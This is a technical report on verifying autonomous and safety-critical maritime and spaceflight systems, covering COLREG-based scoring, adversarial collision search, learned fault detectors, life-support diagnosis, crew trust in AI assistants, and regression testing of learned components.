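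Simulations can hide timing faults when their models exchange values only at set moments. If the exchange happens once a second, a message 0.3 seconds late may appear to be on time. Late messages were one of Roa's reasons for keeping engine functions in the machinery control system, so this kind of fault is better tested with the real controller and network.

A simulator for testing navigation systems also needs other ships. The test system in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* follows a proposal by DNV, then called DNV GL. It combines a detailed model of the ship and its sensors with a virtual world of weather, charts and traffic. A test manager generates scenarios, searches for those in which the navigation system performs badly, and scores the results. The paper argues that real-world testing alone can't make these systems safe to deploy. DNV's *Proving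 the case for simulation-based testing* describes the company's work on automatic, large-scale simulation tests for fishing vessels.

### Turning a collision rule into a score

People cannot judge thousands of simulated encounters by eye, so a computer needs a formula to pass or fail each one. The formula must express the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which were written for human navigators. Under one rule, when two power-driven vessels meet head-on with a risk of collision, each must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side.

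Engineers often write the formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. With illustrative numbers, two requirements might be:

- at every moment, the distance to the other ship is at least 500 metres;
- whenever a head-on encounter begins, the ship turns at least 15 degrees to starboard within the next 60 seconds.

The formulas also give a score. For the first requirement, the score is the smallest distance between the ships during the encounter, minus 500 metres. If that distance is 620 metres, the score is +120 and the ship passes; if it is 430 metres, the score is −70 and the ship fails. A score of +2 is also a pass, but the team can use it to decide where to look for a failure.

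Torben's *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* tests a collision avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. The system must keep a safe distance, complete its mission and comply with the COLREGs. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, estimates how untested scenarios would score against these requirements and how uncertain each estimate is. The method uses these estimates to choose what to simulate next, favouring scenarios where the score may be low or is still very uncertain. It found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

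The hardest part is choosing the numbers. The COLREGs describe a head-on encounter as a meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses but don't give an angle for "nearly", so engineers have to choose one. One team might choose 15 degrees to either side of the bow, and another 5.

If another ship approaches from 10 degrees on the port side, the 15-degree limit makes the encounter head-on, and the autonomous ship should turn to starboard. With the 5-degree limit, the ships are crossing, and the autonomous ship should normally hold its course because the other ship is to port. A turn to starboard would therefore pass a test that uses the 15-degree limit and fail one that uses the 5-degree limit. Under the COLREGs, a navigator who is in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on. This favours the wider limit, but the software would still need a criterion for deciding when an encounter is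 in doubt.

A team comparing two navigation systems should therefore check that both were scored with the same formulas. A result such as "98 per cent compliant with the COLREGs" means little without the angles, distances and times used to calculate it.

### Searching for a collision

A fixed set of ordinary encounters can be too easy a test. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a controller that learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator. It behaved correctly in all 100 runs of a head-on encounter and in all 100 runs of a crossing from each side. These results support a failure rate below about 3 per cent for each type of encounter, at 95 per cent confidence. But the runs were slight variations on three simple situations, and the paper gives no guarantee for more complicated ones.

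Alternatively, a program can search for dangerous situations. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a ship with a collision avoidance system and two other ships controlled by a learning program, which could change each of their routes up to five times. The program scored higher for bringing them close to the first ship and lower for abrupt turns, a penalty that kept the traffic reasonably plausible. It trained on 100 traffic situations, and a typical training run took more than five days on a high-performance computer.

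The first ship originally avoided collisions by turning to starboard. Sitorus and colleagues then changed it to turn to port and reran the test.

| Collision avoidance system | Training of the attacking program | Collisions in 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | Against this system | 68 |
| Turns to starboard | Against this system, for longer | 70 |
| Turns to port | Only against the starboard system | 19 |
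| Turns to port | Further training against both systems | 55 |

The drop from 68 to 19 is the most useful result for anyone who tests software updates. Most of the apparent safety improvement disappeared when the attacking program had time to adapt. A team that reruns only its old tests after an update could also overestimate the improvement, because those tests target the old version's weaknesses. The team should rerun them and then search again for weaknesses.

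The figure of 68 per cent doesn't estimate how often the ship would collide in service, because real ships don't usually try to hit each other. The system under test was also simplified and had a known weakness. One bad rule could cause all 68 collisions, so the count doesn't show how many defects the system has.

The situations without a collision are also hard to interpret. In some, the attacking ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target. In another situation, two of the three learning methods that Sitorus and colleagues compared failed to cause a collision, but the third caused one with a wide approach and a sharp turn. So when a search finds nothing, the navigation system may be good or the search may be poor. Testers can check the search by planting a known defect in the navigation software and seeing whether the search finds it.

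### Detectors that learn from healthy machines

The trials described so far test equipment before it sails. Engineers can also use data from healthy equipment to build a fault detector that runs both during checks at the pier and later at sea. The invented example below shows the method's three steps.

Engineers record a healthy engine's speed, load, air temperature and exhaust temperature once a minute, and fit a model that predicts the exhaust temperature from the other three. They then test the model on healthy readings that weren't used to fit it. Suppose its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4°C.

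Next, the detector scores each new reading by dividing the prediction error by 4°C. If the model predicts 410°C and the sensor reads 424°C, the score is 3.5. A conventional alarm set at 480°C would not sound at 424°C, which is normal for an engine under a heavier load, but the detector can flag the reading as too hot for the current load.

Finally, the engineers choose the score that triggers an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would trigger an alarm on about 0.27 per cent of healthy readings. A 30-day mission has 43,200 readings, so the remote operator would get about 117 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce this to about three false alarms, but would also make the detector less sensitive to faults. If a fault raises the exhaust temperature by 14°C, 69 per cent of readings would exceed the lower threshold, but only 31 per cent would exceed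 the higher one.

The detector could instead wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. This works well against random noise but less well against errors that last for hours, as they might when the ship enters warmer water than the training data covered. The owner would need about 90 days of healthy running without a false alarm to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector averages less than one in 30 days.

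The data from a 720-hour bench run would be a natural starting point for such a detector, but they include no examples of healthy behaviour in waves because the engine ran only on land. The detector might therefore flag the first rough day at sea as a fault. It can also miss a real fault if, for example, a pump was already worn when the engineers collected the "healthy" data, because it will treat a worn pump as normal. Regular retraining on recent data can have the same effect, since a fault that grows slowly enough becomes part of the detector's baseline.

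### The ALADDIN glider trial

The ALADDIN project tested learned detectors on underwater gliders, which use wings to move forward as they repeatedly sink and rise. Glider faults are hard to diagnose because the vehicles carry few sensors and operate far from anyone who could inspect them.

The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* explains that a good understanding of normal operation can minimise false alarms. It gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose battery voltage, charge and rudder angle all showed unusual patterns. The cause was a strong current from the side, which might have spoiled the survey but did not require any repairs.

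The team recommends giving a detector information about the surroundings as well as the vehicle, and suggests calculating quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as drag. A gradual increase in drag in warm water may point to marine growth on the hull, even though no single reading looks wrong. The same calculation could be useful for a USV that has spent weeks at a pier.

A new vehicle has few fault records of its own. ALADDIN's detector, called MASNet, tries to get around this by looking for patterns that different gliders share, so that data from other vehicles can help with the new one. In July 2021, the project tested it with data from a glider working off Mallorca. University of York's *Verification of understanding requirements* describes the results in order:

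- In the early part of the trial, MASNet correctly labelled the glider as healthy.
- It correctly identified the loss of a wing.
- It gave three isolated reports that the glider was leaning to one side, at times when operators had manually changed its pitch.
- It correctly detected a lean that the team had created by moving balancing weights.
- In the final stage, the glider had several wrong trim and ballast settings at once. MASNet mostly labelled it as either healthy or leaning.

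The lean was a physical condition on a real vehicle at sea, which makes this better evidence than an altered signal in a simulator. However, people created the fault on purpose, and it may have been cleaner than one that develops naturally. The last stage is perhaps the most informative, because the detector sometimes reported that all was well when several things were wrong together in a combination that never occurs on normal missions.

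Two of the successes are weaker than they look. The team had used data from the early, healthy part of the trial to adapt MASNet to this glider, so the correct labels there weren't an independent test. It also judged the wing result against a simple rule that compares the glider's average roll on the way up and on the way down. If that rule works, an operator worried about lost wings could use it instead, so a learned detector needs to be shown to work on faults for which nobody has written a rule.

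The description of the trial gives no overall detection rate or false alarm rate, and the three isolated reports aren't enough to calculate either without the number of healthy readings around them. A shipowner buying such a detector should ask for both rates, the number of separate faults behind them, and the share of those faults that arose in service. The number of faults matters because a thousand readings from one damaged glider are evidence about only one fault.

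MASNet also needs the same set of sensors in service as in training. If a shipyard adds a temperature sensor or replaces an engine, the owner may have to retrain the detector and test it again. Labelling old data for retraining can be too expensive, so the ALADDIN team favours methods that can learn from partly labelled records.

Before a mission, a shore team could test a detector much as the glider team did, by creating a small, reversible fault. The team might partly close a cooling water valve on a running engine, within the maker's limits, and check that the detector's score crosses the threshold before the ordinary temperature alarm sounds. Someone then has to fully reopen the valve, and a second person should confirm that it is open.

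## Life-support faults and experiments with crews

Submerged submarines and crewed spacecraft rely on automatic equipment to keep the air breathable. Sensors measure oxygen, carbon dioxide, total pressure, and trace gases such as carbon monoxide, which overheated materials give off. Controllers use the readings to release oxygen, run fans and operate the scrubbers that remove carbon dioxide.

A nuclear submarine makes its oxygen by splitting water. Its scrubbers pass the air through a liquid amine, a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated, and pumps then send the gas overboard. According to NASA, Orion, the capsule that carries its astronauts to the Moon, uses a chemical compound that absorbs carbon dioxide and water vapour from the cabin and releases them when exposed to space, without heating. One bed of the compound absorbs while another empties, so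 valves must keep switching the airflow between them. If a valve sticks, the crew can be left breathing air from a bed that is already full.

### Bad air or a bad sensor

When a reading looks wrong, the crew have to work out whether the air has changed or the instrument is faulty. They can first compare the reading with that of a second fixed sensor. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, the air is probably bad, unless someone calibrated both sensors from the same faulty gas bottle. A portable sampler that works on a different principle avoids this problem, and the crew can carry it around to check whether the bad air is confined to one area.

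They can also do a mass balance, which compares the reading with the amount of gas that people and machines could have added or removed. For a sealed compartment:

change in concentration per hour = (carbon dioxide produced − carbon dioxide removed) ÷ volume of air

Suppose, for illustration, that ten people share a compartment with 400 cubic metres (400,000 litres) of air, and each breathes out 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. The scrubber removes all 200 litres an hour, so the carbon dioxide level stays at 0.5 per cent. If the scrubber stopped completely, the level would rise by 200 ÷ 400,000, or 0.05 percentage points, an hour.

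Now suppose the fixed sensor's reading rises from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in half an hour. A real rise of that size would take 1,200 litres of carbon dioxide, but ten people breathe out only 100 litres in that time, so a failed scrubber can't explain it. A sensor fault is the most likely cause. However, a fire or a leaking carbon dioxide extinguisher could also add that much gas, so the crew shouldn't silence the alarm because of this calculation alone. They should measure carbon dioxide in several places with the portable sampler and check the carbon monoxide reading for signs of a fire.

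A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent over four hours is more likely to be real, though it looks much less alarming. It amounts to 400 litres, or 100 litres an hour, which is the rate to expect if the scrubber were removing half as much gas as it should. At that rate the level would reach 2 per cent after another 56 hours. On a month-long voyage, that is a reason to turn back or repair the scrubber.

The same calculation gives a simple test before departure. With the hatches shut and all ten people aboard, the crew turn the scrubber off for two hours. The carbon dioxide reading should rise by 0.1 percentage points, then start to fall when they turn the scrubber back on at full power. If the reading doesn't change, the sensor is stuck. If it rises too little, the compartment may be leaking, so the leak rate is worth measuring first. A team at SAM, a research habitat in Arizona, planned a similar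 experiment to measure a room's leak rate, the carbon dioxide from one person sealed inside it, and how well a scrubber captured the gas and released it again.

In April 2026, NASA's Artemis II mission carried four astronauts around the Moon. Shortly before the engine burn that would take them out of Earth orbit, a warning indicated that the cabin might be leaking. Ground controllers saw that the pressure was stable, and the flight director later called the warning a "false indication", according to JOE.ie's *Artemis II crew received terrifying message*. Astronaut Jeremy Hansen said the crew had to consider whether they were losing air, which could have sent them home early.

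Stable cabin pressure is good evidence against a large leak, but weaker evidence against a small one if a regulator adds gas to maintain the pressure. The leak would then show only as a higher flow from the tanks. A submarine crew keeping radio silence would have to do all of these checks themselves.

### Orion's life support before Artemis II

The uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022 did not test the full life-support system. Artemis II was the first crewed flight test to validate it (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2026), so NASA had to justify that flight mainly with component and ground tests.

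*Amine Swingbed Payload Testing on ISS* describes an experiment to show that Orion's method of removing carbon dioxide works aboard the International Space Station. On the ground, engineers put a test version of the capsule through an 11-month campaign and then did functional tests of its life support. NASA reports that the data matched the engineers' predictions. The capsule that would carry the crew went into a vacuum chamber for more tests in November 2024, according to *Artemis 2's Orion capsule goes into altitude chamber*.

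Testers found the most serious life-support flaw in equipment for a different mission. The system in the Artemis II capsule "appeared to be flawless" until late 2023, according to AmericaSpace's *Orion Spacecraft Enters Rarefied Air with Vacuum Test* (2024). Then a controller for the Artemis III capsule failed its acceptance test, which a new unit must pass before it is installed. The controller drives the motors that move valves in the ventilation system. Testers had applied a high current and a severe voltage to the motor output to test the protective circuit, and a component failed immediately.

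The cause was a design error that let stray voltage linger in the circuit. Artemis II boxes with the same circuit had passed the same test. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, gave Sloss (2024) a likely reason in *NASA, Lockheed Martin working to resolve Artemis II Orion issues*: the boards came from different suppliers, and the Artemis II boards may have happened to contain unusually robust components.

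So the pass had shown that those particular parts survived the test, but very little about the design. When one of several identical ships fails a check, the engineers need to look again at the others that passed it.

NASA then went through the affected circuits system by system:

| Controller | What NASA did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and humidity valves | Installed a corrected box in a new place and bypassed the old one | The function must work, but the old box was buried deep in the capsule |
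| Oxygen regulator | Replaced the faulty circuits | The function must work, and the crew depend on it directly |
| Valve between the inner and outer cooling loops | Planned to switch off its power and leave it partly open | Other valves can regulate the cooling, and reaching this one would mean separating the capsule from its service module |

NASA fixed both breathing systems, and the difficulty of reaching a box affected only how it did so. Kshatriya told Sloss that good confidence and redundancy would not have been enough for these systems, since they are in direct contact with the crew. NASA accepted the defect in the cooling valve. It could defend that decision because engineers had analysed the temperatures with the valve fixed in one position, and because an unpowered valve no longer depends on the suspect circuit.

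Bypassing the old box also avoided much of what NASA calls penalty testing, the repeat checks required after engineers disconnect something that has already passed. Engineers also had to analyse the new location to show that the box would not face harsher conditions there. Meanwhile, others planned to stress spare parts from the Artemis II batch on the ground, hoping that any weakness in the batch would appear there first.

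NASA moved the target launch date from the end of 2024 to September 2025, and Kshatriya attributed the new date to the life-support electronics and the retesting they required. The rocket launched on 1 April 2026. The flight plan kept the crew in Earth orbit for about a day before the burn for the Moon, so they could test the life-support system with four people breathing while they could still get home quickly.

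Some problems appeared only in flight. On the first day the crew reported a blinking fault light on the toilet, and NASA says that they and mission control got the toilet working again. Strickland, Wattles and Prisco (2026) report in *5 takeaways from NASA’s biggest test in decades* that waste water later would not drain fully into space, and that the toilet was sometimes unusable when its tank filled up. Near the end of the flight a smoke detector went off, which the commander called a "tense" moment, according to The Independent's *Artemis II astronaut describes ‘tense’ moment inside spaceship* (2026).

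### Diagnosing a fault with an AI assistant

Researchers at Texas A&M University built an assistant called Daphne-AT for crews that cannot quickly get outside help, and tested it on simulated life-support faults. The Artemis II crew could ask Houston for help within seconds, but a crew on the way to Mars could not, nor could a submarine crew out of contact.

Daphne-AT receives live sensor data and alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range. It then searches for a cause in a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked items covering components, their known anomalies and the procedures that fix them. The crew can question Daphne-AT in ordinary language. According to Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022) in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, most of the knowledge in the graph came from procedures used in NASA's Human Exploration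 Research Analog (HERA), a mock spacecraft in Houston where volunteers live for weeks at a time.

The clearest results come from a laboratory experiment with 12 people, on average about 25 years old and with scientific or technical backgrounds. Each did one session with the assistant and one without, and had to resolve five urgent anomalies in each, such as a failed carbon dioxide remover. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, gave these averages:

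| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Workload score | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situational awareness score | 5.19 | 4.41 |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002 for each). The third is borderline, and in a later write-up Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) said total situational awareness did not change significantly. They also reported that participants took less time with the assistant. More than 70 per cent of the participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

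This was a favourable test for the assistant because the anomalies were based on HERA's systems and the participants followed HERA's procedures, which were also the main source of the knowledge graph. A real vessel will sooner or later have a fault that isn't in the database. The assistant also relies on sensor data, so a bad sensor could lead it to the wrong diagnosis, just as it could the crew. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, 2022) describes a planned version that could combine the crew's evidence with the sensor data and update its diagnosis. A crew could then enter the reading from their portable sampler.

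The benefit shrank when the team moved to HERA, where the participants included engineers and pilots. In the first mission, four crew members each worked alone on six anomalies, three with the assistant and three without, and then worked on six harder ones as a group. Selva and colleagues wrote at that stage that all their results showed significant improvements. After more crews had taken part, the assistant had no significant effect on how long people took to resolve an anomaly, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

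Selva thought that training and experience explained part of the difference, since the HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more practice with the anomalies. If that's right, a ship would gain most from such an assistant when a watch-keeper is new or the crew have rarely practised handling the fault. It may add little for an engineer who knows the plant well.

### Trusting an assistant that is often wrong

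A crew should trust an accurate assistant more than an inaccurate one. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do. They randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations and one without.

The assistant's accuracy affected how well people performed, how hard they had to work and how confident they were in their answers, but it had no significant effect on their trust in the assistant. Explanations increased both trust and performance. These results are a bit worrying, because a fluent explanation might also increase trust in a poor assistant. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy on trust.

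Differences in trust scores can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compared the laboratory novices, who averaged 30.7 on a standard questionnaire, with 16 expert participants in HERA, who averaged 26.0 when working alone and 30.6 in groups. The gap of 4.7 points between the novices and the experts working alone is weak evidence that experts are more sceptical, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1 and could well be due to chance.

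For a team approving an assistant before a mission, counting the crew's mistakes would be more useful than asking them about trust in a questionnaire. The team could run 20 practice faults, make the assistant give a plausible wrong diagnosis in five, and record how often the crew follow it. A crew who follow all five wrong diagnoses trust the assistant too much, regardless of their questionnaire answers.

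How an assistant expresses doubt also matters. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) found that people did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but coped better if the assistant gave numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons instead of a verbal rating. A crew told "scrubber fan 55 per cent, sensor 40 per cent" would know to check the sensor before taking the fan apart.

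### Sixty seafarers and a drifting compass

The Daphne-AT participants knew they were there to solve anomalies, but people on watch first have to notice that something is wrong. Researchers at Newcastle University tested this with 60 seafarers in a ship's bridge simulator and reported the results in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025).

Half of the participants were qualified officers and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. Just before the exercise, each watched one of two five-minute videos. The behavioural video explained situational awareness, complacency and automation bias (the tendency to believe a machine without checking). The technical video covered the autopilot, the electronic chart and the radar.

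Each person then kept a 30-minute watch alone. The autopilot steered due west, there was paperwork to fill in, and alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a real bridge. After 12 and a half minutes, the gyrocompass that the autopilot was following began to drift. The ship turned slowly to port, by one degree a minute, while the main display still showed the correct heading. A second gyrocompass and the electronic chart showed the true one. At 25 minutes an alarm warned that the ship was too far off its track. (At 12 knots, it would have been about 500 metres off by then.)

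| Step | Behavioural video (30 people) | Technical video (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the fault | 15 | 3 |
| Switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass | 5 | 3 |
| Also asked the engine crew to test the steering gear | 2 | 1 |

If the videos had made no difference, a gap as wide as 15 to 3 would occur less than once in 500 experiments. Rank mattered less, and cadets who had seen the behavioural video did not differ significantly from qualified officers who had seen the technical one.

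The researchers concluded that behavioural training also improved diagnosis, but the lower rows of the table don't really support this, because five against three and two against one are too close to tell apart. All three people who noticed the fault after the technical video went on to switch compasses, compared with a third of those who noticed it after the behavioural video. Three people are far too few to prove anything, but the behavioural video may have taught people to look and the technical one may have helped them know what to do next, so an operator probably needs both.

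The count of three full diagnoses is also rather strict, because it includes only people who asked for a steering test. The eight who changed compasses had already dealt with the cause.

The experiment had no comparison group that watched a neutral video or no video, so it can't show how much better the behavioural training is than none. People who have just heard about complacency may also guess that something is about to go wrong. This matters less for a check before departure, since a master could give the same five-minute talk just before the watch begins. It is unknown whether the effect lasts until the third night at sea.

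### Alarms that people stop hearing

Only nine of the 60 people noticed the drift before the alarm sounded. Of the other 51, nine noticed it afterwards and 42 missed the fault despite the alarm. By then they had heard several alarms that required no action, and this one came just when the next routine alarm would have been due.

The Newcastle researchers saw this as a sign of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because so many earlier alarms were false or unimportant. That is plausible, but the paperwork may have distracted the participants. Everyone in the experiment heard the routine alarms, so separating the two explanations would have required a group that heard only the real alarm.

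The usual questionnaires did not distinguish people who missed the fault from those who noticed it. Those who missed it scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on situational awareness and reported a similar workload. An operator who feels alert and can state the ship's speed may still not notice that the compass is broken.

Software that raised an alarm when the two compasses differed by 3 degrees would have detected this fault after three minutes, while the fastest of the 60 seafarers took 6 minutes and 39 seconds. A shore team should therefore automate such comparisons where it can, and use people to look for faults that simple comparisons would miss.

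### Taking over from the automation

The Newcastle participants stood on a simulated bridge, where they could see the ship's wake and the rudder indicator. If an uncrewed vessel transmits only the first compass's heading, even an attentive remote operator could not detect the drift, so a check at the pier should confirm that both compass readings reach the control station.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, doubt that people can act as a reliable back-up on highly automated warships. They argue that people are poor at monitoring repetitive processes, and that automation tends to fail quickly and in the most complicated situations. An operator must then take over with little warning, without having followed events, and perhaps out of practice. Operators get almost no experience of the task if the automation works nearly all the time,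 but automation that works only some of the time saves little labour.

Car designers can reduce the problem with a planned handover, in which the driver has time to prepare or the car pulls over. Frizell and Weir point out that this may not be possible on a warship after battle damage. They recommend avoiding designs in which the automation is in control but a person has to monitor it or step in at short notice.

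They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, and the IMO's code instead requires people who are always ready to take over. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the vessel can stay safe without help for a while. An operator who has ten minutes because the ship has slowed down or stopped in open water is in a much better position than one who has 20 seconds. Before a mission, the team can plant faults without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice each one, understand it and regain control. The vessel's fallback state should last longer than the longest of these times, with some margin.

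### Small groups and pretend danger

Most of these experiments are small. Even in the Newcastle study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who would notice the fault after the behavioural video runs from 31 to 69 per cent. Small studies can also miss useful effects, so the HERA result doesn't rule out that Daphne-AT saved those crews time.

A ship's own drills have the same weakness. If eight operators each face one planted fault and all eight notice it, the true detection rate could still be as low as 69 per cent. Repeating the drill with the same eight people and the same fault adds little evidence, because they now know what to look for.

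The effect of simulated danger on the results is harder to judge. The Newcastle researchers expected people to be more alert in a simulator than on a real bridge, where nothing may happen for weeks, so real operators might miss more faults. Real danger could make them more attentive or make them panic.

None of the simulated faults reproduced the effects of bad air on a crew. In a report on crews who have to handle urgent anomalies alone, NASA collected studies in which raised carbon dioxide significantly affected thinking or movement. The Daphne-AT participants diagnosed a failed carbon dioxide remover while breathing ordinary air, but a crew with a real failure might have to do so when the gas was already affecting their judgement. This is a good reason to set the alarm well below the level at which that happens and to write down the first steps of the procedure before sailing.

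## Testing learned components and AI models

A learned component is software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. On an autonomous ship, it might recognise boats and buoys in a camera picture or choose a course that avoids them. The fault detectors tried on underwater gliders are also learned, but they only raise alarms, while a learned controller can steer the ship to the wrong place before anyone has read an alarm.

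### Why a pump is easier to clear

A shore team can write down the flow and pressure a healthy pump should deliver at a given speed. If the team measures both at a few speeds, it can reasonably assume that the pump behaves similarly at speeds in between.

Nobody can specify the correct output for every picture a camera might take, or even for every encounter between two ships. The collision regulations give no number for a "safe distance" or angle for a head-on encounter. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), this is one reason why verifying that software applies the rules reliably is still a major challenge. Testers often have to compare the software with human judgement instead, although experienced navigators disagree with each other.

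A learned component may also fail on inputs unlike its training data. A component trained on pictures of a harbour in summer still produces an answer when given a picture of drifting ice, and the answer may not indicate that it is a guess. Passing on two similar pictures doesn't guarantee a pass on a third, because low sun or a wet lens may change the result.

Updates also make learned components difficult to test. Replacing a seal in one pump does not affect the other pumps, but retraining a neural network, the usual kind of learned component, to recognise objects better in fog can change how it classifies a fishing boat in clear daylight. This happens because the network uses much the same stored numbers for every input.

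### Written limits and unfamiliar scenes

The operating limits that the IMO's code calls for, such as a minimum visibility for a camera-based lookout, mostly cover conditions that the ship can measure. A learned component is also limited by what its training data covered. For example, a ship can be within every written limit on a calm, clear day and meet a burning boat, even though its software's training data included no fires. The ship therefore also needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs.

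Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tried such a monitor on harbour and ship pictures. It has four steps:

- A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures, describes the scene in one sentence.
- A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
- The monitor compares this list with those from 1,000 ordinary pictures and finds the closest match. The anomaly score is 1 minus the similarity of that match.
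- If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alert. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2375 because 95 per cent of the ordinary pictures, each compared with the rest, scored no higher.

The monitor flagged all 10 pictures that the researchers had edited to add hazards, such as a dock on fire or floating containers. It also flagged about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary pictures. With only 10 hazard pictures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

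False alarms are the more immediate problem. The monitor handles roughly one picture every one or two seconds, so a 4 per cent rate would mean 1,700 to 3,500 false alarms a day. They would probably come in bursts, since consecutive pictures look alike, but even so no operator could investigate them all. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards. The team should also add ordinary pictures from the mission area to the comparison set, or an unfamiliar but harmless coastline could trigger alerts all day.

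Another kind of monitor is meant to give advance warning. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a learned model of the vessel that predicts its next state and whether that state will be unlike those in the model's training data. The method beat two alternatives in most scenarios, but its performance varied between vessels and with the amount of noise. An owner with several similar ships should therefore test the monitor on each one instead of reusing the same settings.

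### A language model chooses the fallback

After an alert, a simple fallback action has to keep the vessel safe until a person takes over. The simplest is to stop and hold position. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could choose a better one.

When an alert comes, an ordinary program draws at most 15 short, straight paths on the camera image. It keeps only paths that lie entirely on water, with a margin. The model then chooses one of the numbered paths or holds position.

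The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing divers' flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used AI to edit the fires and signs into real pictures. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them accepted it, and up to three options could count as best.

| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best options |
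|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The model scored higher than the fixed rules, but the evidence that it is better is weaker than the table suggests. Its score of 68 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 52 to 80, which overlaps with the interval for always going to starboard (35 to 65). GPT-5 at that setting was also the best of 21 combinations of model and setting on these same 40 scenes, so its score is probably partly luck. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same test.

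The second row shows that a fallback may not be acceptable. Holding position was not acceptable in 55 per cent of the scenes, so a ship that always stops when in doubt would often have done something most raters didn't want, or at least hadn't clearly endorsed.

Most model failures involved small, easily missed objects. Across the models tested, 64 per cent of the descriptions of diver's flag scenes were in the worst quarter of all descriptions, compared with about 1 per cent of the descriptions of fires. Some of these poor descriptions still included advice to slow down or keep clear, which sounds sensible even if the model mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy. Testers should therefore score hazard identification separately from the quality of the advice.

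The team also ran the system five times on a five-metre research boat in a sheltered harbour. Each time, the model chose a path, the boat began to follow it, and an operator ashore took over and brought the boat safely to a dock. The runs show that the parts work together, but they didn't test the monitor, because someone raised each alert by hand. They also used a slower setting of GPT-5 and a single answer instead of a majority of three.

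That setting took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, the boat would travel about 15 metres at one knot, its speed after an alert, but a ship at 12 knots would travel about 185 metres. Faster settings took about 7 seconds but scored somewhat lower.

The safeguards around the model are easier to test than the model itself. If the model's answer came too late or in the wrong format, or if no path was clear, the boat held position and notified the operator, whose joystick always had priority. A shore team can create each of these conditions at the pier and check the response without judging any pictures. Glare could still cause errors in both the model and the program that checks the paths, because they use the same camera. A larger ship should therefore check the paths with radar as well.

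### The same scenarios for every version

Regression testing of a learned component needs a fixed set of scenarios to rerun on each new version. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) points out that templates based on the collision regulations make head-on, crossing and overtaking cases easy to repeat and interpret. These templates vary only as much as their designer allows, so the set should also include recorded traffic and every failure found in trials or service.

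The test set also needs encounters with several ships. The collision avoidance system that Sitorus and colleagues attacked dealt with other ships one at a time, in order of priority, and couldn't account for several threats at once. Scenarios with only one other ship would never have exposed this limitation.

Each developer still has to build a set of test scenarios largely alone. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), which used 4,049 critical traffic scenarios, found no standard simulation for comparing autonomous vessels. One company's pass rate therefore can't be compared directly with another's.

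The total score is also a poor guide to whether an update is safe. Suppose a team runs 400 scenarios on two versions of a navigation system:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 382 | 6 |
| **Old version fails** | 9 | 3 |

The new version passes 391 scenarios and the old one 388, but the new version fails six that the old one passed. If five of those six involve small boats at dusk, and the ship is due to enter a fishing port at dusk, the team should keep the old version for this voyage.

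Some models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so the team has to repeat each scenario. If a model fails a scenario one time in five, it still has a 51 per cent chance of passing three times in a row. The team should also keep some scenarios hidden from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to the test without making it better at sea.

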